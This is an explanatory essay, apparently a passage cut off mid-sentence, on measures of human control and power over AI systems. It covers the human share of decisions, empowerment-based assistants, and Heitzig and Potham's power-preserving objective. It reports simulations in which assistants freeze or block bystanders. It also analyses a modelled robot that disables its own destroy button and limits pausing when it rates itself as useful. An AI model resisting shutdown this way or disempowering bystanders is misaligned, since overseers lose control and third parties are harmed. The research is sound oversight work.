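The formula treats all variation that the alarm doesn't explain as the person's contribution, whether it comes from knowledge, carelessness or chance. Random reversals produce almost the same share as the students' 46 per cent in the first experiment. Douer and Meyer had to measure sensitivity as well to tell that the students were making mistakes.

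The fourth row is just as awkward, because an inspector who decides entirely alone scores lower than the coin tosser. The inspector and the alarm are both accurate, so they usually agree, and the share measures how well the alarm predicts the decision, not how much the alarm influenced it.

The coin-tosser example doesn't affect Douer and Meyer's predictions, which assume a rational worker who knows how good the alarm is. But they state that the general formula needs no assumption about rationality, and they apply it to real people's behaviour. They write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize different ways to involve humans", and they offer the score as one more tool for comparing designs. They also offer it as a gauge of meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires some causal responsibility. The example is consistent with that premise, which makes a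 positive share necessary but not sufficient for meaningful control, but it shows that a higher share doesn't necessarily mean more meaningful involvement.

The model also assumes no noise inside the combined system. If the worker always obeyed the alarm but a faulty relay reversed one action in ten, the worker would get the 47 per cent. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) avoids this with a related ratio for AI-assisted writing, which counts only the information that the output shares with the human's input. That ratio would give the worker no credit for the relay's errors, but would still give credit for entering the result of a coin toss.

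### Separating judgement from noise

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two scores for a single past decision, for which nobody can compute an entropy. In its example, a person rejects an event that an alarm has correctly flagged. The probability that the event was genuine was 0.72 based on the alarm alone, 0.01 based on the person's own observation, and 0.08 based on both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the first score for the person's share of the information is 79 per cent. This score assumes that the person used the evidence rationally, so someone who had tossed a coin instead would also get 79 per cent.

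The second score, *reasonability*, does detect the coin tosser, since a person who decides at random will often score low. It is e raised to the power U(chosen) − U(best), where U is an action's expected payoff given all the evidence. With payoffs of 10 for a correct decision, −10 for a false acceptance and −20 for a miss, rejecting had an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. Rejecting therefore scores 1, despite the bad outcome, and accepting scores almost 0.

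The score depends on the units. If we write the same payoffs as 1, −1 and −2, the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 1.6 and accepting gets a score of 0.20. An inquiry that counted losses in thousands would find a bad decision more reasonable than an inquiry that counted them in single units.

Another approach scores decisions by how much useful information they contain about the right answer, so a coin toss scores zero. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this to people and an AI who judged faces. The AI's predictions provided about 65 per cent of the possible value, people alone about 15 per cent, and people who saw the AI's predictions only 30 per cent. As with the hard rectangles, people overruled a machine whose predictions were more informative than their own judgments. The original formula would count much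 of the resulting loss as human contribution.

### Scores for the five test rules

To apply the measure to the test rules, treat one voter as the person and the other two as machines, with fair-coin votes throughout.

| Rule and person | Uncertainty left once the machines' votes are known (bits) | Uncertainty about the outcome (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides: A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
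| A decides: B or C | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Majority: any voter | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Unanimity: any voter | 0.25 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Odd-even: any voter | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Fixed outcome: any voter | 0 | 0 | not defined |

Dividing by the uncertainty about the outcome raises the score for unanimity almost to that for majority rule, although a voter is pivotal only half as often under unanimity. The odd-even rule again gets the maximum score. But if the person saw the machines' votes first and always voted to make the outcome yes, both entropies would be zero, so the score would be undefined even though the person had complete control.

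### Rules that require a person to approve

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expect organizations to comply by adding an employee who relies largely on the machine's output, so the human share will probably be minimal. The EU AI Act goes further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes it as requiring that overseers be able to interpret and override outputs and stay alert to their own overreliance. But *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that exempting systems in which a human plays a role gives companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person does.

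If the human share is close to zero over thousands of varied cases, a claim of this kind is empty, because the approvals have changed almost nothing. The share would make a poor legal minimum, though. A factory required to reach 50 per cent could replace its accurate alarm with the weak one, which would raise the share from 12 to 69 per cent but cut correct decisions from 88 to 74 per cent. Override rates are easier to collect but have the same weakness. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking them and reviewing individual cases, but warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight.

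Giving the worker better evidence would be a sounder way to raise the share. If better instruments raised the worker's sensitivity from 1 to 2.3, the share with the accurate alarm would rise to 47 per cent and correct decisions to 93 per cent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an account in which effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A worker who tosses a coin has only the power to affect the outcome.

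*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when there are too many, and that they cannot approve every decision an AI agent makes during a long task. One remedy it proposes is to have people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Comparing this judgement with their final one would also fill a gap in the measure, by showing whether a person who agrees with the machine was following it.

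Even then, a low share doesn't prove that the person is dispensable. Suppose a machine recommends each of two actions half of the time, and an operator follows it in 999 cases out of 1,000 but prevents a fatal accident by overruling it in the other. The operator's share is about 1 per cent, because entropy depends on how often decisions differ, not on what is at stake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, and by that standard the operator may be the most important part of the system. Fatigue could also change an operator's influence abruptly. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modelled decisions in changing conditions and found that a small loss of human sensitivity can push a person over a "Responsibility Cliff", so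 a share measured when staff are alert may not hold when they are tired.

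## An assistant that helps one person and takes control from another

Suppose Ruth, a care home resident who uses a wheelchair, has a robot that moves furniture out of her way. The corridor is narrow, and the robot often leaves chairs in front of Omar's door. Ruth can now reach more places, but Omar can reach fewer. Researchers in robotics and AI use a score called *empowerment* that describes what Omar has lost. It measures, in bits, how much difference a person's actions can make to what happens next. A voting index or the human share wouldn't describe his loss, because nobody voted on this and Omar doesn't share any decision with the robot.

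### What a key is worth in bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the score as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. But counting moves isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

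Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. A person sends a signal by choosing actions and receives it some steps later through their own senses. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel,

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the sequence of actions, S is what the person perceives afterwards, and I is mutual information. The maximum runs over all possible ways of choosing the actions, including random ones.

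Suppose Ruth is locked in her room, where she can go to the bed, the desk, the window or the armchair. Her position afterwards shows exactly which of the four she chose, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With a key she can also reach twelve places outside, so her empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A second key to the same door doesn't increase it further, because it doesn't let her reach anywhere new.

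Now suppose Ruth can only stay in or try the door, and the lock opens half the time. If she tries the door with probability q, she gets out with probability q/2, and the mutual information is H(q/2) − q. It is 0.31 bits at q = 0.5 and peaks at 0.32 bits at q = 0.4. If the lock always opened, the maximum would be 1 bit.

Ruth's score of 0.32 bits describes her situation and doesn't depend on how often she tries the door. Four times in ten is the rate that achieves the maximum in the calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, stress that the probabilities that achieve the maximum differ from the ones an empowerment-driven agent acts by.

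### Assistants that clear the way

An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what they want. For example, a robot that controls several doors would not increase the person's empowerment by opening one that is too small for them, or one that leads to a place they can already reach. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this idea with real users.

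In one simulation by Du and colleagues, four heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. One robot tried to infer the person's goal from their movements, counting every cell as a possible goal. It succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. A robot that increased the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when a robot only had to decide between two known goals. Du and colleagues also tested a simpler substitute for empowerment with real people playing the computer game Lunar Lander, and it raised the players' success rate.

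*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more complex settings. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, its assistant and a simulated cook earned an average reward of 91. The average was 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with the earlier method.

The main risk of building an assistant to increase a person's empowerment is that people often want things that reduce their options. A family with a new baby has fewer choices of holiday, but few people would want an assistant that discourages them from having children. The same program could reduce a political opponent's empowerment if somebody reversed one sign in its objective.

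### Predictable people score zero

Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum to make the calculation practical. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, calculated for the way the person and the assistant actually behave. An assistant can estimate this from what it observes, whereas the maximum depends on behaviour it may never see.

The change makes the score depend on how varied a person's behaviour is. The table compares the two versions for Ruth.

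| Ruth's situation | What she does | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, 4 places | picks one at random | 2 | 2 |
| Has a key, 16 places | picks one at random | 4 | 4 |
| Has a key, 16 places | goes to the garden nine times in ten, otherwise to the armchair | 4 | 0.47 |
| Has a key, 16 places | always goes to the garden | 4 | 0 |

If Ruth always goes to the garden, the home could lock every other door without lowering her effective empowerment. It could also raise her effective empowerment by making her behaviour more erratic, much as the factory worker could raise the human share by tossing a coin.

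In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave. This is true under the original definition, which takes a maximum, but under the formula they go on to use, a key adds nothing if its owner never uses it.

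Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) generalize this point in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. When a person pursues a goal without randomness, their actions generate only as many bits of information as they reveal about the goal, which is zero if we already know it.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use the dependence on variety to train a coding assistant. They show that effective empowerment for a single action can't exceed the entropy of that action, so a programmer typing routine, predictable code has very little empowerment. They trained the assistant to complete text only as long as a language model gives the continuation a high probability, and then to stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. Of 18 people who tried it, 78 per cent preferred it to an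 untrained assistant that suggested up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained assistant's.

This works because programmers seldom care about routine code. But Ruth may care a great deal about her daily trip to the garden, even if it is predictable.

### Nine bits of coloured lamps

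The original maximum avoids this problem, but it counts every distinguishable result equally, including results that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far this can mislead an assistant. In care home terms, suppose Ruth might want to go to any of four places, and the robot can offer her one of two things for the next three minutes:

- A panel of seven coloured lamps. Each minute she can switch one lamp or do nothing, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The doors stay shut.
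- A ride to any of the four places. She can set off in any of the three minutes or not at all, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, or 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the lamps, even though she could then reach none of the places. Adding more lamps and more minutes widens the gap without limit. The example is artificial, but the mismatch is real, because people care whether a room is clean and not where each particle of dust lies.

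Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward a person gets. But the proof assumes that the goals people might have are spread evenly over all possible states, so a person would be as likely to want a particular pattern of lamps as to want to be in the garden.

Empowerment also doesn't reflect whether the buttons are wired correctly. If their destinations were swapped, so that each button always took Ruth to a particular wrong place, her empowerment would still be 3.7 bits. She could work around the fault if she knew about it, but otherwise she would never get where she wanted.

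An operator could look for both faults in the home's records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. Suppose people have four possible goals, reach the one they want 90 per cent of the time, and would reach it 25 per cent of the time by chance. By their formula, the records then contain at least 1.37 bits about what people wanted. With crossed wires the success rate is zero, yet the formula still gives 0.42 bits, because always getting the wrong thing is also informative. The operator therefore has to check that the success rate is above chance before interpreting the number of bits.

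### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Most of this research involves one person and one machine, so it can't describe what happened to Omar. Yang and colleagues add him to the model. A *user* has an assistant, and a *bystander* shares the space but gets no help. In the revised 2026 version of their paper, they add up a person's effective empowerment over time,

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Eₜ],

where π is the way the assistant behaves, Eₜ is the person's effective empowerment at time t, the outer E[…] is an average over possible courses of events, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives later moments less weight. *Bystander disempowerment* is

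D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

with both terms calculated for the bystander. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the reference. Suppose Omar would have 2 bits at each of ten moments with a reference robot, but has 1.5 bits with a robot trained to help Ruth. Ignoring the discount, D is 20 − 15 = 5 bits. The robot doesn't have to intend this, or even to have any information about Omar's goals.

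Their main theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ bits, compared with the reference. Let η be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant takes such actions. Let ε be the most that all its other behaviour can give back to the bystander. The theorem states that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

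ηδ > ε.

If the robot blocks Omar's door six extra times and he loses at least half a bit each time, he loses at least 3 bits. If the robot can give him back at most 2 bits in other ways, he ends up at least 1 bit worse off.

The theorem is close to bookkeeping. Its proof doesn't use the user's gain, though that gain explains why a trained assistant would choose such actions. Each loss also covers Omar's whole future, so the losses from successive actions can overlap, and the product shouldn't be read as the size of his loss. The theorem still helps an auditor decide what to check. A narrow corridor harms nobody by itself, so the auditor needs to find out how often the assistant exploits it.

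### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues tested this on 400 randomly generated layouts, each a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The user starts trapped behind boxes, so the assistant has a way to help.

The researchers tested four kinds of assistant in 100 layouts each. Two kinds had a body that took up a square and could move only adjacent boxes. The other two had no body and could move any box. One of the bodiless kinds could also freeze the bystander for three time steps. The researchers trained each assistant in two ways, either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They compared the trained assistants with one that acted at random.

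| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximizing the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has by far the largest difference. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to stop those movements. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what the researchers saw in the layout they examined, where the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

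The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference when the assistant could move any box, but not with the weaker assistants. Greater ability didn't always make things worse. Among the empowerment-maximizing assistants, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant no longer needed a body, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

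In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximized the user's empowerment, but not when it inferred the user's goal. In a second, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had nothing to gain from moving it.

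The bystander in the corner was no worse off than at the start. The layout counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Using this reference treats failing to free somebody as taking control from them, which is a moral judgement made here without discussion. The reference also differs between rows. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which sets a lower standard and may explain part of the 27 per cent. The lower standard can't explain the gap between 27 and 96 per cent, because both figures use the same reference.

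The definition also counts any loss, however small. If an assistant had no effect on the bystander, random variation would make D positive about half the time. So unless the researchers applied a threshold, rates between 43 and 61 per cent are weak evidence of harm on their own. The 96 per cent rate is much stronger evidence.

The experiments measured something close to, but not the same as, effective empowerment. The program varied a person's first move, let everybody move at random for the next two steps, and recorded where that person ended up. This avoids giving predictable people a score of zero, but places that take three deliberate steps to reach add hardly anything to the score. The measure also excludes a person's influence over anything except their own position.

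Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small grids leave out much of what matters in real settings, such as continuous movement and people who can't see everything. Their simulated people also followed fixed route-planning programs. Omar would complain, move the chairs himself or ask the staff to reprogram the robot, but the simulated bystander could do none of these things. The results show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in a care home.

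### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

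The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. In the one layout the researchers describe in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having help. It seems reasonable for Ruth's robot to sometimes take longer so that Omar can get out of his room. How much longer depends on the weight each person gets, and the researchers used equal weights because the theory doesn't determine what they should be.

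The assistant also needs to know what actions are open to every bystander, which may be unrealistic in a crowded building. A more basic problem is that adding the scores may not make sense at all. Heitzig and Potham criticize the empowerment literature for not dealing with aggregation across several people.

### Two shirts and one bit

Ada and Ben, the residents who dress for dinner in separate rooms, illustrate the problem. Suppose a waiter sees only whether their shirts match. If Ben always wears white, Ada can choose whether the shirts match, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Likewise, if Ada always wears white, Ben has 1 bit. But if Ben tosses a coin to choose his shirt, Ada's choice doesn't change the chance of a match, so she has 0 bits.

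Adding the first two scores gives 2 bits, yet what the waiter sees has only two possible values and can't contain more than 1. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, describe the shared environment as a "choke point" through which everybody's influence has to pass. They borrow a tool from telecommunications, where several senders often share a line. If R is the result, the numbers of bits R_A and R_B that Ada and Ben can send through it must satisfy

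R_A ≤ I(A; R | B),

R_B ≤ I(B; R | A),

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A, B; R).

The pairs that satisfy all three limits form the *capacity region*. The first two limits apply to each person when the other's choice is known, and for the shirts each is 1 bit. The third limit applies to the two people together and is also 1 bit. Ada or Ben can have the whole bit, or they can split it, but they can't both have all of it.

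Splitting the bit takes some coordination. If Ada varies her shirt on even dates while Ben wears white, and they swap roles on odd dates, each gets half a bit per evening on average. Without such a schedule, the best they can do on equal terms is to each wear white most evenings and blue about one evening in eight. Each then gets only 0.21 bits, because each person's choices add noise to the other's. Capdepuy and colleagues use the same odd-even rule as an example, and find that shared information lets two agents reach otherwise impossible combinations, although the total stays at 1 bit.

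The same limit applies to larger groups. With thirty residents and the odd-even rule, each resident has 1 bit if the other 29 keep their choices fixed, so the individual scores add up to 30 bits. The result still contains only 1 bit, and dividing it equally would give each resident a thirtieth of a bit.

The next table applies both versions of the score to the five test rules. In the second and fourth columns, the other two votes are fixed and known, and the score is an average over their four possible combinations. In the third and fifth, the other two voters decide by tossing coins.

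| Rule | Each voter, others fixed (bits) | Each voter, others tossing coins (bits) | Total, others fixed | Total, others tossing coins | Most the outcome can contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | A: 1; B and C: 0 | A: 1; B and C: 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Odd-even | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

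A voter's empowerment equals their pivotality if the other votes are fixed, and is almost the same as their informativeness if the others vote by tossing coins. An AI system that maximized voters' total empowerment could therefore end up with either the odd-even rule or a dictatorship, depending on what its designers assumed about the other voters.

Real people's votes are neither fixed nor as unpredictable as coin tosses. If B and C each vote yes 80 per cent of the time under the odd-even rule, A has 0.10 bits. This intermediate figure is the most realistic of the three, but it depends on B's and C's habits as well as on the rule.

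### Strong agents, leaders and crowds

The newest work, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), treats everyone else's actions as interference. To calculate the scores, each agent chooses the behaviour that gives it the most information about its own future, and this repeats until no agent can gain by changing.

In the two-shirt example, this leaves at least one person with a score of 0. If Ben favours one colour, Ada does best to choose hers by coin toss, which reduces Ben's score to 0. Ada's own score may then be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, depending on how predictable Ben is. The roles could equally be reversed, and the rule doesn't determine who gets the higher score.

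The researchers simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor set to maximize its own empowerment, and the motors' relative strength often determined which one gained control. When one motor was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright, held it there and restrained the weaker one through the tendon. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant one would. If the second motor was instead set to empower the first, the first pendulum could stand up with much less power of its own.

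They also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which everybody worked to empower a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew in the opposite direction to the rest. The others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. This is an extreme version of the example of Ruth's robot, in which the other 99 agents are both the assistants and the bystanders.

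In another flock, of 125 agents, each agent acted to protect its own empowerment. The agents split into two streams that moved in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher than it would have under ordinary flocking rules. Those rules would have led them to share one direction, and average empowerment would have fallen steadily. Shah and colleagues describe the split as resistance to the loss of freedom that comes with consensus. But people have often worked to reach agreement, and an AI system told to raise average empowerment might treat that agreement as a loss.

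Individual scores add up to the correct total when each person affects a separate part of the world. If Ruth and Omar each have a lamp in their own room, they have 1 bit each and 2 bits together. Capdepuy and colleagues simulated two agents in a one-dimensional corridor who could each step left, step right or stay put. When at least two empty squares separated them, they couldn't collide, and they had 3.17 bits together, twice what one would have alone. When they were side by side, they had 2.5 bits together, or 2.58 if they coordinated their moves. An AI system that maximized the residents' total empowerment might therefore keep them out of each other's way, even if they wanted to spend the evening together.

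## An objective that tells an AI to preserve everyone's power

Empowerment counts results that nobody wants, and there is no agreed way to combine several people's scores. To address both problems, Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for AI systems that counts the goals a person could reach and gives the most weight to whoever has the least power.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) presented the first version of this objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their 2026 paper derives most of the formulas from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. The AI system, which they call the robot, needs only a list of goals people might have, a model of how people would act on each goal, and a model of how the world responds. It does not try to infer people's actual goals, because these change and are hard to identify from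 behaviour.

### From one goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of situations that a person might want to be in. The person's *capability* C for that goal is

- 1 if the goal is already met,
- 0 if the process has ended without meeting it,
- otherwise γ times the expected value of C one step later.

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. If Ruth is one step from the garden, the lift works nine times in ten, and γ is 0.99, her capability for being in the garden is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The calculation assumes that Ruth pursues this goal, the robot follows its own policy, and everybody else pursues their own goals. It averages over all the goals those other people might have.

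A person's *goal-attainment power* combines the capabilities for all possible goals into a number of bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

Suppose ζ = 2, there is no discounting, and Ruth can reach the garden and the library nine times in ten each and the dining room half the time. Her power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25) = 0.90 bits. If she could always reach all three, it would be log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms leave no other formula, apart from the value of ζ and the choice of unit:

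- The names of the goals must not matter, more capability must always count as more power, and goals that are equally reachable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Together, these conditions require a sum over goals of some function of C.
- Moving capability from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one must raise the score. This makes the function curve upwards.
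- Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. This makes the function a power of C, and the upward curve means that ζ must exceed 1.
- Power over two unrelated matters must add up, which requires the logarithm.

The second condition favors reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the coin tosser has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

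The axioms don't determine how far above 1 to set ζ. The main argument for 2 concerns a person who can't influence which of k outcomes occurs. If the outcome is fixed, the person has 0 bits. If all k outcomes are equally likely, the person has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest that this second value should mirror the log₂ k bits of somebody who controls the outcome completely, and only ζ = 2 gives −log₂ k. On this argument, a fixed outcome is the neutral midpoint and a random one is worse than having no choice, which matters a great deal for voting.

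The objective also adds a model of human behaviour to empowerment, which doesn't account for people's expectations or mistakes. In the first version, people act partly from habit and partly by deliberate but fallible choice, and their expectations about others reflect social norms. For example, the robot drives on the right because it expects people to expect this, and because people could reach fewer goals after a collision.

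The two measures can therefore rank situations differently even in simple cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with no useless controls or crossed wires, and compared empowerment with a score that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Protecting whoever has least

The next step combines everybody's power at one moment:

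P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is above 0. Each person adds a burden of 2^(−ξI) to the sum, which shrinks as their power grows. Suppose ξ is 1, Ruth has 4 bits and Omar has 2. The burdens are 1/16 and 1/4, so P is 1.68 bits. If the robot raised Ruth to 6 bits by blocking Omar's door and leaving him with 1 bit, the burdens would be 1/64 and 1/2, and P would fall to 0.96. Yang and colleagues gave their user and bystander equal weights, but here the weights depend on how little power each person has.

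Two axioms matter most. The first is that adding an imaginary person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so nobody can offset other people's losses by becoming enormously powerful. The second, on inequality, is that either moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, or some losses are so large that no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for them.

Heitzig and Potham prove that taking someone from 1 bit to 0 can't be justified by any gain to k others who start with 1 bit each, if

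k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

A person with 1 bit of power can settle one yes-or-no question, so this protects their last choice. Setting ξ = 1 protects them from one other person, and setting ξ = 2 protects them from three. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

In a home with thirty residents, ξ = 1 doesn't protect everyone's last bit of power. The robot could take away one resident's last bit if it raised two others from 1 bit to slightly more than 2. Preventing it from sacrificing one resident's last bit to benefit the other 29 would require a ξ of at least log₂ 30, or about 4.9. The result also doesn't apply to people who start with less than a bit. Two residents with a quarter of a bit each give a lower P than one resident with a full bit and one with none, so the robot would concentrate the power. When people are above the minimum and have many options,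 the robot can take one option from a person if it gives two to somebody with the same number, or five to somebody with twice as many.

Each person counted also lowers P. If thirty residents have 4 bits each, P is 4 − log₂ 30 = −0.91, and it rises to −0.86 if one of them leaves. Discharging the resident with the least power would raise P most. The home could remove the incentive to discharge residents by continuing to count anyone who leaves or dies, with whatever power they have left. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics will cause problems in very large settings, but this problem can also arise in a single home.

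### From the present to a policy

The robot must also weigh present power against future power, and safe plans against risky ones. Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ],

where the sum runs over time, t is the number of steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's own discount, and E is the average over possible futures. A larger η favours an even level of power over time, and a larger ρ favours certainty. The axioms at this stage also allow formulas that are indifferent to inequality and risk, or even favour them. Heitzig and Potham choose the version that is averse to both.

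Each future moment adds to the sum inside the brackets, so a shorter future scores higher than a longer one with the same level of power. The designer must therefore represent a catastrophe as a long period in which people have no power, rather than end the model there.

The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after that action. With β = 5, it is 32 times as likely to take an action as one whose Q is 1 bit lower. Heitzig and Potham chose this soft maximization because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized it could drive those aspects to terrible levels.

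### Menus, confirmations and promises

Suppose the robot decides how many dishes to put on Ruth's menu. A longer menu offers more goals, but also more chances to pick the wrong dish. If Ruth's reliability is β_h, the best number of dishes is

k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1).

If Ruth makes the wrong choice between two options about 5 per cent of the time, her β_h is about 3, and with ζ = 2 the robot would offer her 19 dishes. In the same model, she would get the dish she wanted only 53 per cent of the time. With five dishes she would get it 83 per cent of the time, but her power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. The robot avoids endless menus, as Heitzig and Potham claim, but it still offers far more dishes than many people would find comfortable. It would offer about 1,000 dishes to someone who errs only once in a thousand two-way choices.

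Because people make these mistakes, the robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts after k matching answers in a row and starts again if an answer doesn't match. Each answer takes one step, and γ is 0.99. The best k is 2, an order and one confirmation. This cuts the chance of doing the wrong task from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent and raises the person's power from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. Requiring a third matching answer would lower the person's power slightly because of the delay.

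The exact number of confirmations depends on details of the model. In the first version, Heitzig and Potham discounted only the failed rounds, and the robot asked for two. Both calculations assume that the robot's objective counts only present power. A person who hasn't yet made an irreversible choice still has the power to make it, so if the objective also counted future power, the robot would ask more often and could exasperate a resident.

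The robot also has a reason to make binding promises about how it will respond. Suppose it can label two buttons "task A" and "task B", leave them unlabelled, or do task A without asking. A person who understands the labels has 1 bit of power. With unlabelled buttons the person can only guess, which gives log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit, while doing task A unasked gives 0 bits. The measure therefore ranks unlabelled buttons below no buttons, and likewise ranks the unexplained remote control to the universe below having no remote control.

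That ranking can take a choice away from someone who makes mistakes. With ζ = 2, a choice between two options scores above 0 only if the person gets what they want more than 71 per cent of the time, because 0.71² is about one half. If a resident with dementia pressed the wrong button 30 per cent of the time, the robot would do task A unasked rather than act on a single press. Asking for one confirmation would raise the resident's capability to 0.82 and make the choice worth offering again. So whether the resident keeps a say could depend on whether the designer thought of letting the robot ask twice.

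### Pause allowed, destruction prevented

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button gives the person another choice, but pressing it takes away the robot's help, temporarily for the pause button and permanently for the destroy button. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In a simulation, the person had a baseline power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working as long as it expected the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

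By their approximation, that limit is inversely proportional to the value of the robot's help. If the help were worth 100 instead of 10, the robot would allow pausing only if it expected a press in fewer than one step in a hundred. People would have less control over a robot that considered itself more useful, even if it was wrong about its usefulness. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models. An inflated estimate of the robot's value would be an especially dangerous example.

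They suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will break down or start acting against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too much, and possibly to leave the destroy button working.

Other side effects follow from the same objective:

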